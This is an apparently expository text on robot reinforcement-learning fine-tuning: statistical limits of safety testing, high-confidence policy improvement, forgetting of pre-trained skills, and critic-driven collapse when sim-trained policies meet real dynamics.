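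A safe final policy therefore does not mean that learning was safe. The robot in the invented example might fall in 40 of its first 60 episodes and never again, so a test of the final policy would find no falls. Conversely, if a backup controller prevented every fall during training, the robot may fall when it runs the final policy without that controller.

### What zero violations establish

Suppose a frozen policy completes 100 independent trials without a violation, such as a fall. If its true probability of a violation per trial is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at p = 0.0295. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3%, so a robot that makes 1,000 trips a year could still fall about 30 times. The limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so showing that violations happen in fewer than one trial in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

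The calculation assumes that p is the same in every trial and that the trials don't influence one another. Fine-tuning violates both assumptions, because the policy changes from episode to episode and a fall in one episode becomes training data for the next. A record with no falls then describes a succession of policies, while the robot's owner wants to know about the last one. In an extreme case, the first 99 policies never fall and the hundredth falls 90% of the time, yet the record would still show no falls one time in ten. The remedy is to freeze the policy and run 100 new trials, which takes more robot time.

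Training runs with different random seeds are closer to independent than steps within a run. Daneshmand and colleagues had no failures in four trotting runs. If each run counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a failure during a run is 53%, so the result is weak evidence of safety even though each run contained many steps.

### Noise, seeds and averages

The invented curve is smooth, but real ones are noisy, and the deepest fall is especially sensitive to noise because it is measured at the lowest point. If a policy never changes and its returns have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10 between episodes, the worst of 150 episodes will typically score about 29, so the policy appears to fall by 26 points. Averaging the returns in blocks of ten episodes reduces this apparent fall to five or six points. A better check is to run the frozen policy for just as long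 and measure its apparent fall.

Exploration noise can also create a false regression, because many researchers turn off the randomness in a soft actor-critic policy's actions during tests. Suppose the pre-trained policy earns 55 with the noise off and 48 with it on. If the zero-shot score comes from a test with the noise off and the learning curve comes from training episodes with it on, the policy seems to lose seven points before the first update. Both scores should use the same setting. Testing the final policy with the noise off usually makes sense if the robot will run that way. Counts of violations during learning have to include those caused by the noise, because the robot makes those random movements.

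Results also differ between runs that start from the same checkpoint, because each random seed leads to different actions and different samples from the replay buffer. As and colleagues repeated each real-robot experiment with three seeds and report the mean and standard error. Using three seeds is understandable when each run takes hours of someone's time, but the resulting intervals are wide. For example, if the final returns are 80, 85 and 90, the mean is 85 and the standard error is 2.9. If results are normally distributed across runs, a band of one standard error on either side of the mean contains the true mean only 58% of the time. The 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side, from about 73 to 97.

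Averaging the curves across runs before measuring regression can hide it. If three runs each fall by 35 points, but at different times, the average curve never falls by more than about 12. Measuring the deepest fall in each run and then averaging those falls avoids this problem.

The interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, is a popular way to keep a single odd run from dominating the average. If eight runs end at 20, 78, 82, 84, 86, 87, 88 and 90, their mean is 76.9 and their interquartile mean is 84.75. The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, but it leaves out the collapse to 20, which is the most important result in a study of regression. With so few runs, listing every result is best.

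### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers usually save many checkpoints during training and often report the best one's score, which is inflated because it is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 30% and each gets 64 attempts, the best will typically score about 40%. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables and similar objects, reports the three best checkpoints of each policy, chosen by their success in the evaluation itself, and calls the figures optimistic. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this bias.

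In fine-tuning, reporting only the best checkpoint also hides any regression if the pre-trained policy is among the candidates, because the best checkpoint can't score below it.

Engineers also have to choose a checkpoint before testing any on the robot. Khor and Weng studied this problem with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. After the training reward levels off, it still fluctuates, and the checkpoints from this period differ in ways that the reward doesn't capture. They tested 13 of these checkpoints on the real robot, which had to step in place, and compared the resulting ranking with several predicted ones. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking by training reward correlated negatively with the real one. Rankings from a second simulator had correlations below 0.25, with or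 without an adversary that pushed the robot.

Their alternative is a pessimistic score. They record how often each reward occurs in the second simulator, then shift weight towards the bad rewards as far as a limit k allows, and rank the policies by the resulting average. For small k, this score works out as

mean reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward

so it penalizes policies with uneven rewards. It reached a correlation of up to 0.55 with the real ranking. In a harder test with five policies on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, the simulator's ranking by a stability reward had a correlation of −0.3 with the real one. The pessimistic score raised this to as much as 0.9.

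These results are promising but based on little evidence. The value of 0.55 comes from the best choice of k, which nobody would know in advance. With 13 policies, it also falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Two random rankings of five policies correlate at 0.9 or more about one time in 24.

Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the pessimistic ranking is never less reliable than the plain one, but its first step is wrong, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. Reweighting does not always reduce the variance of the reward, as the proof requires. If a robot earns 1 in 99% of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.0099, and raising the weight of the bad states to 10% increases it to 0.09. A robot that occasionally falls is likely to have rare, very bad states like these.

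### High-confidence policy improvement

Instead of measuring regression afterwards, one can test each new policy before the robot adopts it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed such a test. Let L(π_new) be a lower confidence bound, a number that the new policy's true return exceeds with probability of at least 1 − δ. The rule is:

adopt π_new if L(π_new) ≥ J_B(π_old); otherwise keep π_old

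With δ = 0.05, a policy that is worse than the old one passes at most 5% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. The old policy collects a set of trajectories, each a complete record of one episode.
2. The algorithm uses a fifth of them to find one promising new policy.
3. It uses the other four fifths to calculate the lower bound for that policy.
4. If the bound is high enough, the new policy takes over. If not, the old one stays and collects more data.

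The split matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good by chance. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the chance of error could rise from δ to 2δ.

The third step estimates the return of a policy that has never run. It multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by an importance weight:

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

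Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often are given larger weights. This gives the right answer on average, but individual weights can be enormous. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each recorded action, the weight is 2.7 after 20 steps and about 10²¹ after 1,000 steps, the length of a walking episode in the experiments of As and colleagues.

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show how badly this can affect a bound. They used 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. True returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. A textbook inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000. Their solution was to cap each weighted return at a value c, which can only lower the average and so keeps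 the bound valid:

L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n)

Here Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the n capped returns. They chose c on a separate 5% of the data. The new bound was 0.154, compared with a sample mean of 0.191.

With this bound, the full procedure needed 900 Mountain Car trajectories to find a safe improvement, or 400 with extra protection against overfitting. A version that estimates the bound by resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. In practice, all versions wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases.

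Robots rarely have that much data. Levy and colleagues fine-tune with 15 to 30 minutes of real experience, or at most 180 ten-second episodes. Testing the new policy directly on the robot would avoid the weights. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 and the old policy's return is known, it takes about 25 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of ten points, and about 275 for an improvement of three points. But the robot would have to run an untested policy, which the method was meant to prevent.

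Lowering the confidence level to make up for scarce data weakens or removes the guarantee. The experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) include high-confidence policy improvement as a competitor, with δ as high as 0.9 and even 1, which means a confidence of 10% or none at all. In the paper's own approach, as *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes it, the new policy must copy the old one wherever the data leave the effect of an action uncertain and may differ elsewhere, so the new policy isn't tested as a whole. This is easiest to apply when states can be counted. A robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever visits the same state twice, so the method needs a way to decide which states are similar enough to treat as the same.

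The risk of getting a bad policy grows each time the test is repeated. Thomas and colleagues first gave the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds as at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Keeping the bound at 5% over 20 rounds requires δ = 0.0025 in each round, and therefore more data per round.

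The accuracy of the old policy's estimated return also matters. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), which applies the same rule to self-driving cars, compares the new policy's lower bound with a plain estimate for the current policy. If that estimate is too low, a worse policy can pass. Even a correct test of the return can pass a policy that falls more often, because a faster gait may gain enough reward to offset the extra falls, so violations need a separate test.

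On the invented learning curve, the rule would probably have kept the policy from episode 30 off the robot. But it might also have kept the robot's return at 55, because the policy that eventually reached 85 learned partly from the episodes in which earlier policies did badly.

A dynamics shift undermines a safety test based on importance sampling, because the importance weight corrects only for a change of policy. The probability of a trajectory also contains the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which cancel when both policies act in the same environment. They don't cancel if the old policy walked on the simulator's firm ground (A) and the new one will walk on a slippery floor (B). The correct weight then includes the unknown ratio P_B/P_A at every step. Simulated trajectories therefore can't be used to certify a policy for the real robot.

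The environment must also stay the same after the test. Thomas and colleagues point out that their guarantees are only approximate otherwise, and that advertisers retrain their policies every day for this reason. A robot that passes the test on a dry floor has no guarantee if the floor is later wet.

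## Forgetting during fine-tuning in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a simulated robot arm

Robotics researchers often blame forgetting when a fine-tuned policy collapses. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed case for this diagnosis in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, using two video games and a simulated robot arm. In their experiments, only the task or the set of states that the agent visits changes between pre-training and fine-tuning, while the physics stays the same. We therefore need a separate argument to extend the diagnosis to changed dynamics, such as a robot on a slippery floor.

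### Close and Far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of the new task into two sets, Close and Far. The agent reaches the Close states from its first episode. It reaches the Far states only by going through Close, so it rarely sees Far states until it has learned to handle the Close ones.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm that could already pick up a cylinder and put it somewhere else had to learn to open a drawer first. Early in fine-tuning, all its data came from the drawer stage, because it never got any further. Every update changed weights that the network also used for grasping, and there were no grasping data to correct the side effects. The arm lost its ability to handle the cylinder before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn that skill. Wołczyk and colleagues call this forgetting of pre-trained capabilities. It hurts performance on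 the new task because that task depends on the old skill.

The drawer task has a "state coverage gap", meaning that the policy is good in Far but never learned anything about Close. An "imperfect cloning gap" arises when the policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. It is passable everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches Far. While fine-tuning corrects the errors in Close, the policy's behaviour in Far deteriorates.

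### Two small examples

In the simplest of their simulated tasks, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back. Its policy has two parameters, w and b, and steps right with probability

σ(w · observation + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Pre-training covers only the trip home, so the agent has learned to go left.

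Fine-tuning starts on the way out, where the agent has to learn to go right. A gradient step there changes w by −c and b by 1, in some small unit. This raises the number inside σ by 1 + c² on the way out, but also by 1 − c² on the way home, where the agent should go left. With c = 0.1, the increases are 1.01 and 0.99, so the agent unlearns the way home almost as fast as it learns the way out. With c = 1, the trip home is unaffected. In the experiments, the agent also forgot more when c was smaller. It forgot more when the apple was farther away, too, because it then started the trip home less often early in training.

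More training would eventually repair this damage if the agent kept reaching the apple. In a second example, with only two states, a policy can get stuck permanently. The agent moves from the start state to the second state with probability θ, and stays in the second state with probability f = 2|θ − 0.5|. It earns 1 for moving to the second state or staying there, 0 for staying at the start, and −1 for returning to the start. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10.

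The pre-trained policy has θ = 0. It always stays in the second state (f = 1) but never leaves the first. Raising θ gets the agent out of the start state but lowers f, because both probabilities depend on the same parameter. Gradient ascent stops at θ = 0.11, where the value is 2.22. The best policy, θ = 1, lies on the other side of a valley in which the value drops to about 0.3. If f had stayed at 1, the value at θ = 0.11 would have been 5.5 and still rising. (The paper's text swaps the formula for f with that of another example, but the figure caption has the right one.)

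### Four ways to retain a skill

Let π\* be the pre-trained policy, with weights θ\*, and let π_θ be the policy during fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues tested four established methods for preserving old skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing important weights:

Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix and is large if a small change in weight i would greatly alter the policy's action probabilities.

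Behavioural cloning stores a set B of states from pre-training and penalizes the new policy for acting differently there:

E_{s∼B} KL(π\*(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))

The KL divergence is 0 if both policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they differ. Kickstarting uses the same divergence, but averages it over the states that the current policy visits:

E_{s∼π_θ} KL(π\*(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))

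Episodic memory, which adds no penalty, permanently reserves part of the replay buffer for old transitions, so it suits off-policy algorithms such as SAC. The three penalties apply only to the policy, so the critic can change freely.

### NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The pre-trained policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion recorded transitions. It scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, so this is a case of imperfect cloning. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the policy with a version of PPO and evaluated the final policy from each run over 1,000 games.

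| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained policy, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the score by 88% and left the policy slightly worse than one trained from scratch. With EWC, the score fell less but still ended below its starting point, while kickstarting doubled it.

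An untrained critic can't fully explain the collapse, since the team first trained the value function for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because they switched off the bonus for random actions in the runs with a retention method, and that bonus may have contributed to the collapse of plain fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning also benefited from about 8,000 games played by AutoAscend, a better player than the policy that cloning was meant to preserve.

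To see what the policies had forgotten, the team let AutoAscend play until it reached a deeper level, saved the game, and had each policy continue from there. On level 4, kickstarting and cloning both improved the score consistently. On the Sokoban level, where the player solves a box-pushing puzzle for no immediate reward, cloning preserved the skill much better than kickstarting, which gives the agent no practice on a level until it gets there.

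### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game with very sparse rewards. The agent was pre-trained on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned on the full task, which began in Room 1. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. The rate began to rise again after about 20 million steps, when the agent returned to that room, but never fully recovered. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed stable. Behavioural cloning also gave a higher final score than plain fine-tuning or training from scratch.

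The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pre-trained policy had mastered only the last two stages. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with SAC, using at least 20 random seeds. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Plain fine-tuning performed practically the same as training from scratch.

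The policy quickly lost its ability to complete the last stage. After 100,000 steps, its success rate there had already dropped to zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. Larger networks did not reliably help, but storing more old states did. Cloning kept most of its benefit with as few as 100 stored states.

The order of the stages mattered even more. When the two familiar stages came first, plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods, and sometimes slightly better. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because the policy, skills and algorithm were the same and only the delay before the arm needed its old skills changed.

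Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in both of these tasks. The NetHack policy had learned from complete games, so its actions were a sensible guide even on the first level. The arm's policy had never used a hammer, yet kickstarting penalized it for departing from its original, useless movements in the hammer stage. It also provided no practice on the peg, which the arm couldn't yet reach. Behavioural cloning instead leaves the policy free to learn hammering and uses stored states to give it practice on the peg.

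### Warm starts without old data

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (ICLR 2025) that agents don't need to keep old data to avoid forgetting. They studied agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from live data, with the same task and environment throughout.

Most methods of this kind keep using the old dataset. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned policies without it in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete four subtasks. With CQL and IQL, two standard offline algorithms, success fell to almost zero at once and never recovered. With CalQL, which was designed for later fine-tuning, performance fell and recovered, but hardly rose above its original level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop "unlearning" if the policy may recover from it, and "forgetting" if further training can hardly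 undo the damage.

They traced the collapse to the critic. When they reduced the share of old data in each training batch from 25% to zero, the critic's error on new data stayed small, but its error on old data grew sharply. Its values for the new data also dropped far too low at the start of fine-tuning. They attribute this drop to the low values that algorithms such as CQL assign to actions missing from the dataset, to discourage the policy from choosing them. A live agent soon encounters such actions, and their values enter the critic's training target, r + γQ̄(s′, a′). If the true value of the next action is 50 but the critic's estimate is 10, then with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target is 9.9 instead of 49.5. Later updates pass this error back to earlier states, and the policy loses its skill before the critic recovers.

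This can't be the full explanation. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe IQL's values as not conservative at all, yet IQL collapsed as well.

Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), has three steps:

1. Load the pre-trained policy and critic, and discard the old dataset.
2. Run the unchanged policy for 5,000 steps and store the transitions.
3. Train with SAC on new data only, using ten critics, four critic updates per step and one policy update for every four critic updates.

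Smith and colleagues had already started this way with their real quadruped, but Zhou and colleagues tested how much the warm start helps. Without it, their method learned more slowly or much less consistently in three environments. Filling the buffer with random actions instead helped very little, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data at the start. Using 5,000 transitions from the old dataset worked about as well for a simulated hand but much worse in mazes, probably because most of the maze data was unrelated to the current goal. A warm start of 1,000 steps sometimes led to instability, while one of 20,000 steps slowed learning on a kitchen task.

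WSRL beat the other methods that discard old data on most of the seven main tasks, and generally matched or beat methods that keep old data. Adding the full dataset to WSRL's own buffer did not help on average and made WSRL slightly slower later on. The policy still got worse at first, even when the team froze it for 30,000 steps to let the critic adjust, but it then recovered quickly.

They also tested WSRL on peg insertion with a real Franka arm. Offline training on about 17,000 transitions produced a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm start and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a competing method that kept the same data in its buffer but started with an untrained policy, had no successes after 50 minutes. The offline data came from the same task on a physical arm, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from a simulator. Later work by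 As and colleagues tested warm starts for policies transferred from a simulator.

WSRL also needs a reasonable starting policy. On a task where a simulated hand has to move a ball, offline training achieved almost nothing, and WSRL then failed to learn at all.

### How far the two studies conflict

The robot-arm experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues used SAC, an off-policy algorithm, and keeping old data helped considerably. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless class this work as a study of on-policy algorithms, and suggest that off-policy methods need different remedies.

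The more important difference is which states the pre-trained policy can reach. In the tasks where WSRL succeeds, the policy can already do a fair part of the task, so 5,000 steps of its behaviour include many of the states in which it needs its skills. In the four-stage task, the warm-start data would mostly show the arm failing to use the hammer and would contain nothing about the peg. The policy would presumably forget the peg skill as it does in plain fine-tuning, though neither paper tests this.

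The studies also agree that some forgetting is harmless. WSRL's policies moved away from their original behaviour on states from the old dataset, but changed little on the states they now visited. An agent in a maze with one goal can safely forget the corridors it won't use, whereas the robot arm still needs to know how to handle the peg.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple rule for choosing what to preserve. If the pre-trained policy earns a higher return than the average trajectory in the dataset, fine-tuning should stay close to the policy, for instance with a warm start. If the dataset's average is higher, fine-tuning should keep using the data. They tested the rule in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pre-training algorithm. It was right in 45 and predicted the opposite of the actual result in only three.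 It was right in 43 of the 55 cases where either the policy or the dataset was clearly better, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal.

The rule assumes that the dataset comes from the environment where the agent will be fine-tuned. For a robot moving from firm ground to a slippery floor, the high returns in the simulated data are misleading because the same actions would earn less on the new floor.

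### Is the policy or the critic at fault?

More recent work supports both explanations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, treats forgetting as a major obstacle. It cites an earlier agent trained on videos. When that agent's developers removed a KL penalty, fine-tuning made some initial progress and then collapsed. The paper also reports that forgetting is milder when fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones frozen.

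In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples, when both do equally well on the new task. In the language models and robot models they studied, forgetting depended on how far the new policy had moved from the old one, measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the old policy. The NetHack result is in some tension with this, because an on-policy algorithm wiped out most of the policy's skill, although reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning and still forget a lot.

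Other experiments suggest that the critic affects how well fine-tuning works. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) fine-tuned the same HalfCheetah policy, which scored 48, with four different critics. One critic came from the policy's offline training, and the other three came from a separate online run, taken when its agent scored 12, 42 and 52. All three online critics, even the one from the agent that scored 12, led to faster learning and a higher final score than the offline critic. The policy started with the same weights each time, so the difference must come from the critic.

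*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports that in six tasks, a critic pre-trained on offline data gave little or no improvement over a randomly initialized one, and in several it made learning worse. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that a pre-trained critic sped up learning in mazes but not in some other tasks. They also found that the pre-trained policy was essential on the kitchen tasks.

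The two explanations are compatible. A bad critic can push the policy away from good actions, making it lose skills it could have kept. A retention penalty on the policy may prevent this loss even if the critic caused it, so the penalty's success doesn't prove that interference between Close and Far caused the forgetting.

### What changes when the physics changes

Every penalty described above treats the old policy as a good example. This is reasonable for the robot arm because the right way to pull out the peg is the same before and after fine-tuning. But on a slippery floor, the old action may be what has to change.

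As an invented example, suppose that a robot's best stride is 30 centimetres on firm ground and 10 on the slippery floor, and that its loss of reward on the slippery floor is (x − 10)² for a stride of x centimetres. For a policy with a fixed amount of random variation, the KL penalty is also proportional to a squared distance, say λ(x − 30)². The total is lowest at

x = (10 + 30λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the robot settles on a stride of 20 centimetres, twice the best length, however long it trains. With λ = 0.1, it settles on 11.8 centimetres. A penalty that fades during training would avoid this permanent error, and the kickstarting penalty in NetHack halved about every 35,000 updates. But a weak penalty gives less protection against forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can do harm when the old policy is suboptimal, and that it may be hard to tell where the policy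 is worth preserving.

The experiment closest to a sim-to-real gap changed the arm's observations. The policy could already complete two stages, and the new task put copies of those stages before the originals, with a constant added to every observation in the copies. An offset of 0.01 caused no forgetting of the original stages, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting. Small differences in sensing can therefore cause forgetting. However, the physics stayed the same throughout, so the old actions were still correct in the stages the policy forgot.

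A walking robot also differs from the arm because it starts in familiar states. It can already stand and take a step, much like the version of the arm task in which the known stages came first and plain fine-tuning did well. Forgetting could still occur if the robot falls after two seconds on the slippery floor, because steady walking would then be a Far state, as in the imperfect cloning gap. A sim-to-sim test could check this by starting some episodes in mid-stride, much as the NetHack experiments started from saved games. As and colleagues instead attribute collapses on real robots mainly to the critic's errors under the new dynamics.

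Retaining old behaviour makes most sense when only part of the environment has changed. If a robot has to cross a wet floor and then climb dry stairs, it should change its gait on the floor and keep its old one on the stairs. Behavioural cloning could allow this by storing only states from the stairs, if someone knows in advance where the old gait will still work.

Another option is to preserve actions that are known to work on the real robot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this while training in a simulator, by adding a supervised loss on real demonstrations to the reinforcement-learning loss:

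L_total = L_RL + β L_SFT(θ; D_real)

D_real is the set of real demonstrations, and β is the weight on imitating them. The policy can practise extensively in the simulator, but the penalty keeps it close to actions that worked under the real physics. This requires demonstrations on the real robot, which aren't available when a policy is trained purely in simulation.

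## Why fine-tuning fails on real robots: a study of more than 100 training runs

Zhou and colleagues blamed the critic for collapses in tasks where the physics never changed. As and colleagues looked for the same fault in policies moved from a simulator to a real robot. They carried out more than 100 training runs on three physical robots, mostly with soft actor-critic (SAC). When they updated the policy as often as the critic, fine-tuning did not improve the policy on any robot. After a few changes to how the algorithm schedules its updates and uses its data, fine-tuning worked on all three. A robot arm that had often failed to pick up a cube reached an almost perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets and data transfer.

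### Three robots and their gaps

The arm, a Franka Emika Panda, has to find a cube, grasp it and lift it to a target position. Its policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale camera image, the gripper's position and how far the gripper is open. An attempt succeeds if the cube is within five centimetres of the target at the end. In pre-training, the simulator varied the lighting, the colours and the camera's position. The resulting policy could find and approach the real cube, but often failed to grasp and lift it. According to As and colleagues, the causes were contact forces that the simulator didn't model and differences between rendered and real images, so the arm's gap between simulation and reality is partly in sensing.

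The race car is a remote-controlled model that has to park at a given spot as quickly as possible. The policy takes the car's position and velocity as input and outputs steering and throttle commands 60 times a second. It receives reward for moving the car closer to the spot, a bonus for every step the car spends within 30 centimetres of it, and penalties for large or abrupt actions. The policy parked the car successfully in simulation, where tyre friction, motor parameters and mass were randomized. On the real track it often overshot because the simulator modelled drifting poorly, which makes the car the clearest case of a dynamics shift among the three robots.

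The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, has to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The standard simulated task uses commands of up to 1.5 metres per second forward or backward, and a policy trained on that range walked well on the real robot without fine-tuning. The team deliberately cut the range to 0.5 metres per second, which produced a less robust policy with room to improve. The paper states that the real robot received the same narrow range of commands, although one caption mentions commands that the policy had not seen in simulation. Either way, the policy's poor initial performance on the real robot reflects the restricted pre-training as well as the real physics, so the Go1 results are better evidence about repairing a weak policy than about coping with changed dynamics.

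PPO policies with networks of the same size performed as well as SAC policies in simulation. On the real robots, they also started well below the performance that fine-tuning later reached, so SAC was not the cause of the poor starts.

The amount of simulated variety mattered more. Two Go1 policies, one trained on 128 randomized simulations in parallel and the other on 8,192, scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the first was less stable and earned far less reward. However, SAC learns little from each transition when thousands of simulations run at once, because common implementations make only one update each time all the simulated robots take a step. With 8,192 robots, that is one update per 8,192 transitions. The team tried between 4 and 128 updates per step. Performance rose with more updates up to a point that depended on the task, then levelled off, while training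 time kept growing.

### One episode at a time

The real robots learn between episodes. In each episode, the robot follows a fixed policy for 250 steps on the arm and the car, or 1,000 on the Go1. Then a computer makes 1,250 critic updates, a person puts the robot back in its starting position, and the next episode begins with the new policy. The car's episodes last about four seconds. Updating the networks while it drives would be difficult because it needs a new action every 17 milliseconds.

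The update-to-data ratio, the number of updates per real transition, is 5 for the arm and the car (1,250 / 250) and 1.25 for the Go1. A higher ratio gets more learning out of each second of robot time, but the networks train more often on the same few transitions and may overfit to them. After the car's first episode, all 1,250 updates draw on 250 real transitions, unless the buffer already contains other data.

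The manual resets probably make learning easier than it would be without help. A car that skids away from the goal starts the next episode from its usual position, so it never has to learn how to get unstuck. Smith and colleagues' quadruped came closer to learning without help, because it got up by itself after a fall.

### The downward spiral

As and colleagues explain the failures as a feedback loop between the policy, the data and the critic, which they call a downward spiral. For the race car, it might go as follows:

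1. The car runs the pre-trained policy. It brakes late, as it learned to do on simulated tyres, and slides past the goal.
2. The slide enters the replay buffer. The critic's estimates for these states are wrong, because it learned them under the simulator's dynamics.
3. The critic trains on the new data, but its target relies on its own wrong estimate for the next state, so errors can spread from one state to another.
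4. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. Many of these are high only because the critic overestimates them.
5. In the next episode, the changed policy takes the car into other states where the critic is wrong, and the cycle repeats.

Step 4 can do damage even if the critic is nearly right about most actions, because the action with the highest estimate can be the one the critic overestimates most. Suppose the true values of braking early, at a medium distance and late are 40, 50 and 45, and the critic's estimates are 42, 48 and 70. The policy then learns to brake late, which is five points worse than braking at a medium distance.

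Trying an overestimated action should eventually correct the estimate, and this is how SAC normally learns. The errors do little harm when training starts from scratch, because the policy has learned little yet. But a pre-trained policy may change a great deal before enough estimates are corrected, and lose behavior that already worked.

To check this explanation, the team measured the critic's errors on a simulated car after a mild change in its dynamics. For every state and action in each new episode, they took the critic's estimate and subtracted a Monte Carlo estimate based on the rewards the car went on to earn. With ordinary SAC, the critic overestimated the value in a large portion of the new states, and the chart of these errors extends to about 80 points. Undiscounted returns for whole episodes on this task ranged from roughly 50 to 200. In a run with the team's modifications, most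 of the errors were only slightly above zero, and performance remained stable.

The chart shows counts on a logarithmic scale, which makes rare errors conspicuous, so it's hard to tell how common the very large ones were. The 250-step limit could also distort the measurement. A parked car would keep earning its bonus if the episode continued, so if the Monte Carlo sum stops at the limit, even a perfect critic will appear to overestimate the return. But the cut-off would affect the stable run at least as much, because a car that parks more often loses more reward to it, and the errors in that run stayed small.

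### Why the classical guarantee doesn't help

There is a well-known result about when a new policy must be better than the old one. As and colleagues trace their version of it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from an exact identity. If A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy, meaning how much better it is than that policy's average action in state s, then

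J(π_new) − J(π_old) = E_{π_new} [ A_old(s₀, a₀) + γA_old(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The new policy is better if the actions it takes have a positive advantage on average, with later steps counting for less. The trouble is that the robot knows only the critic's estimate of the advantage, Â. An advantage is the difference between two values, the value of the chosen action and the average value of the old policy's actions. If the critic's error in each is at most ε, the estimated advantage can be wrong by up to 2ε, so

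J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ E_{π_new} [ Σₜ γᵗ (Â(sₜ, aₜ) − 2ε) ]

Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the estimated advantage is 0.5 at every step. The weights γᵗ add up to 100, so the expected gain is 50. If the critic's errors are at most 0.1, the true gain is at least 50 − 20 = 30. If they can be as large as 0.4, the lower bound is 50 − 80 = −30, so the new policy may be worse than the old one, though it won't necessarily be. Improvement is therefore no longer guaranteed once the possible error exceeds half the estimated advantage. Over many updates the bounds add up, and the final policy can be worse than the one trained in simulation.

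On the simulated car, some errors reached tens of points. A single steering command lasts a sixtieth of a second and rarely changes the return that much, so the errors were probably much larger than many of the real advantages.

Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy follows the old one most of the time and chooses the apparently better actions only with a small probability. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a later extension, explains why small updates help. Similar policies visit similar states, and as long as they do, the old policy's action values are a good guide to the new policy's performance.

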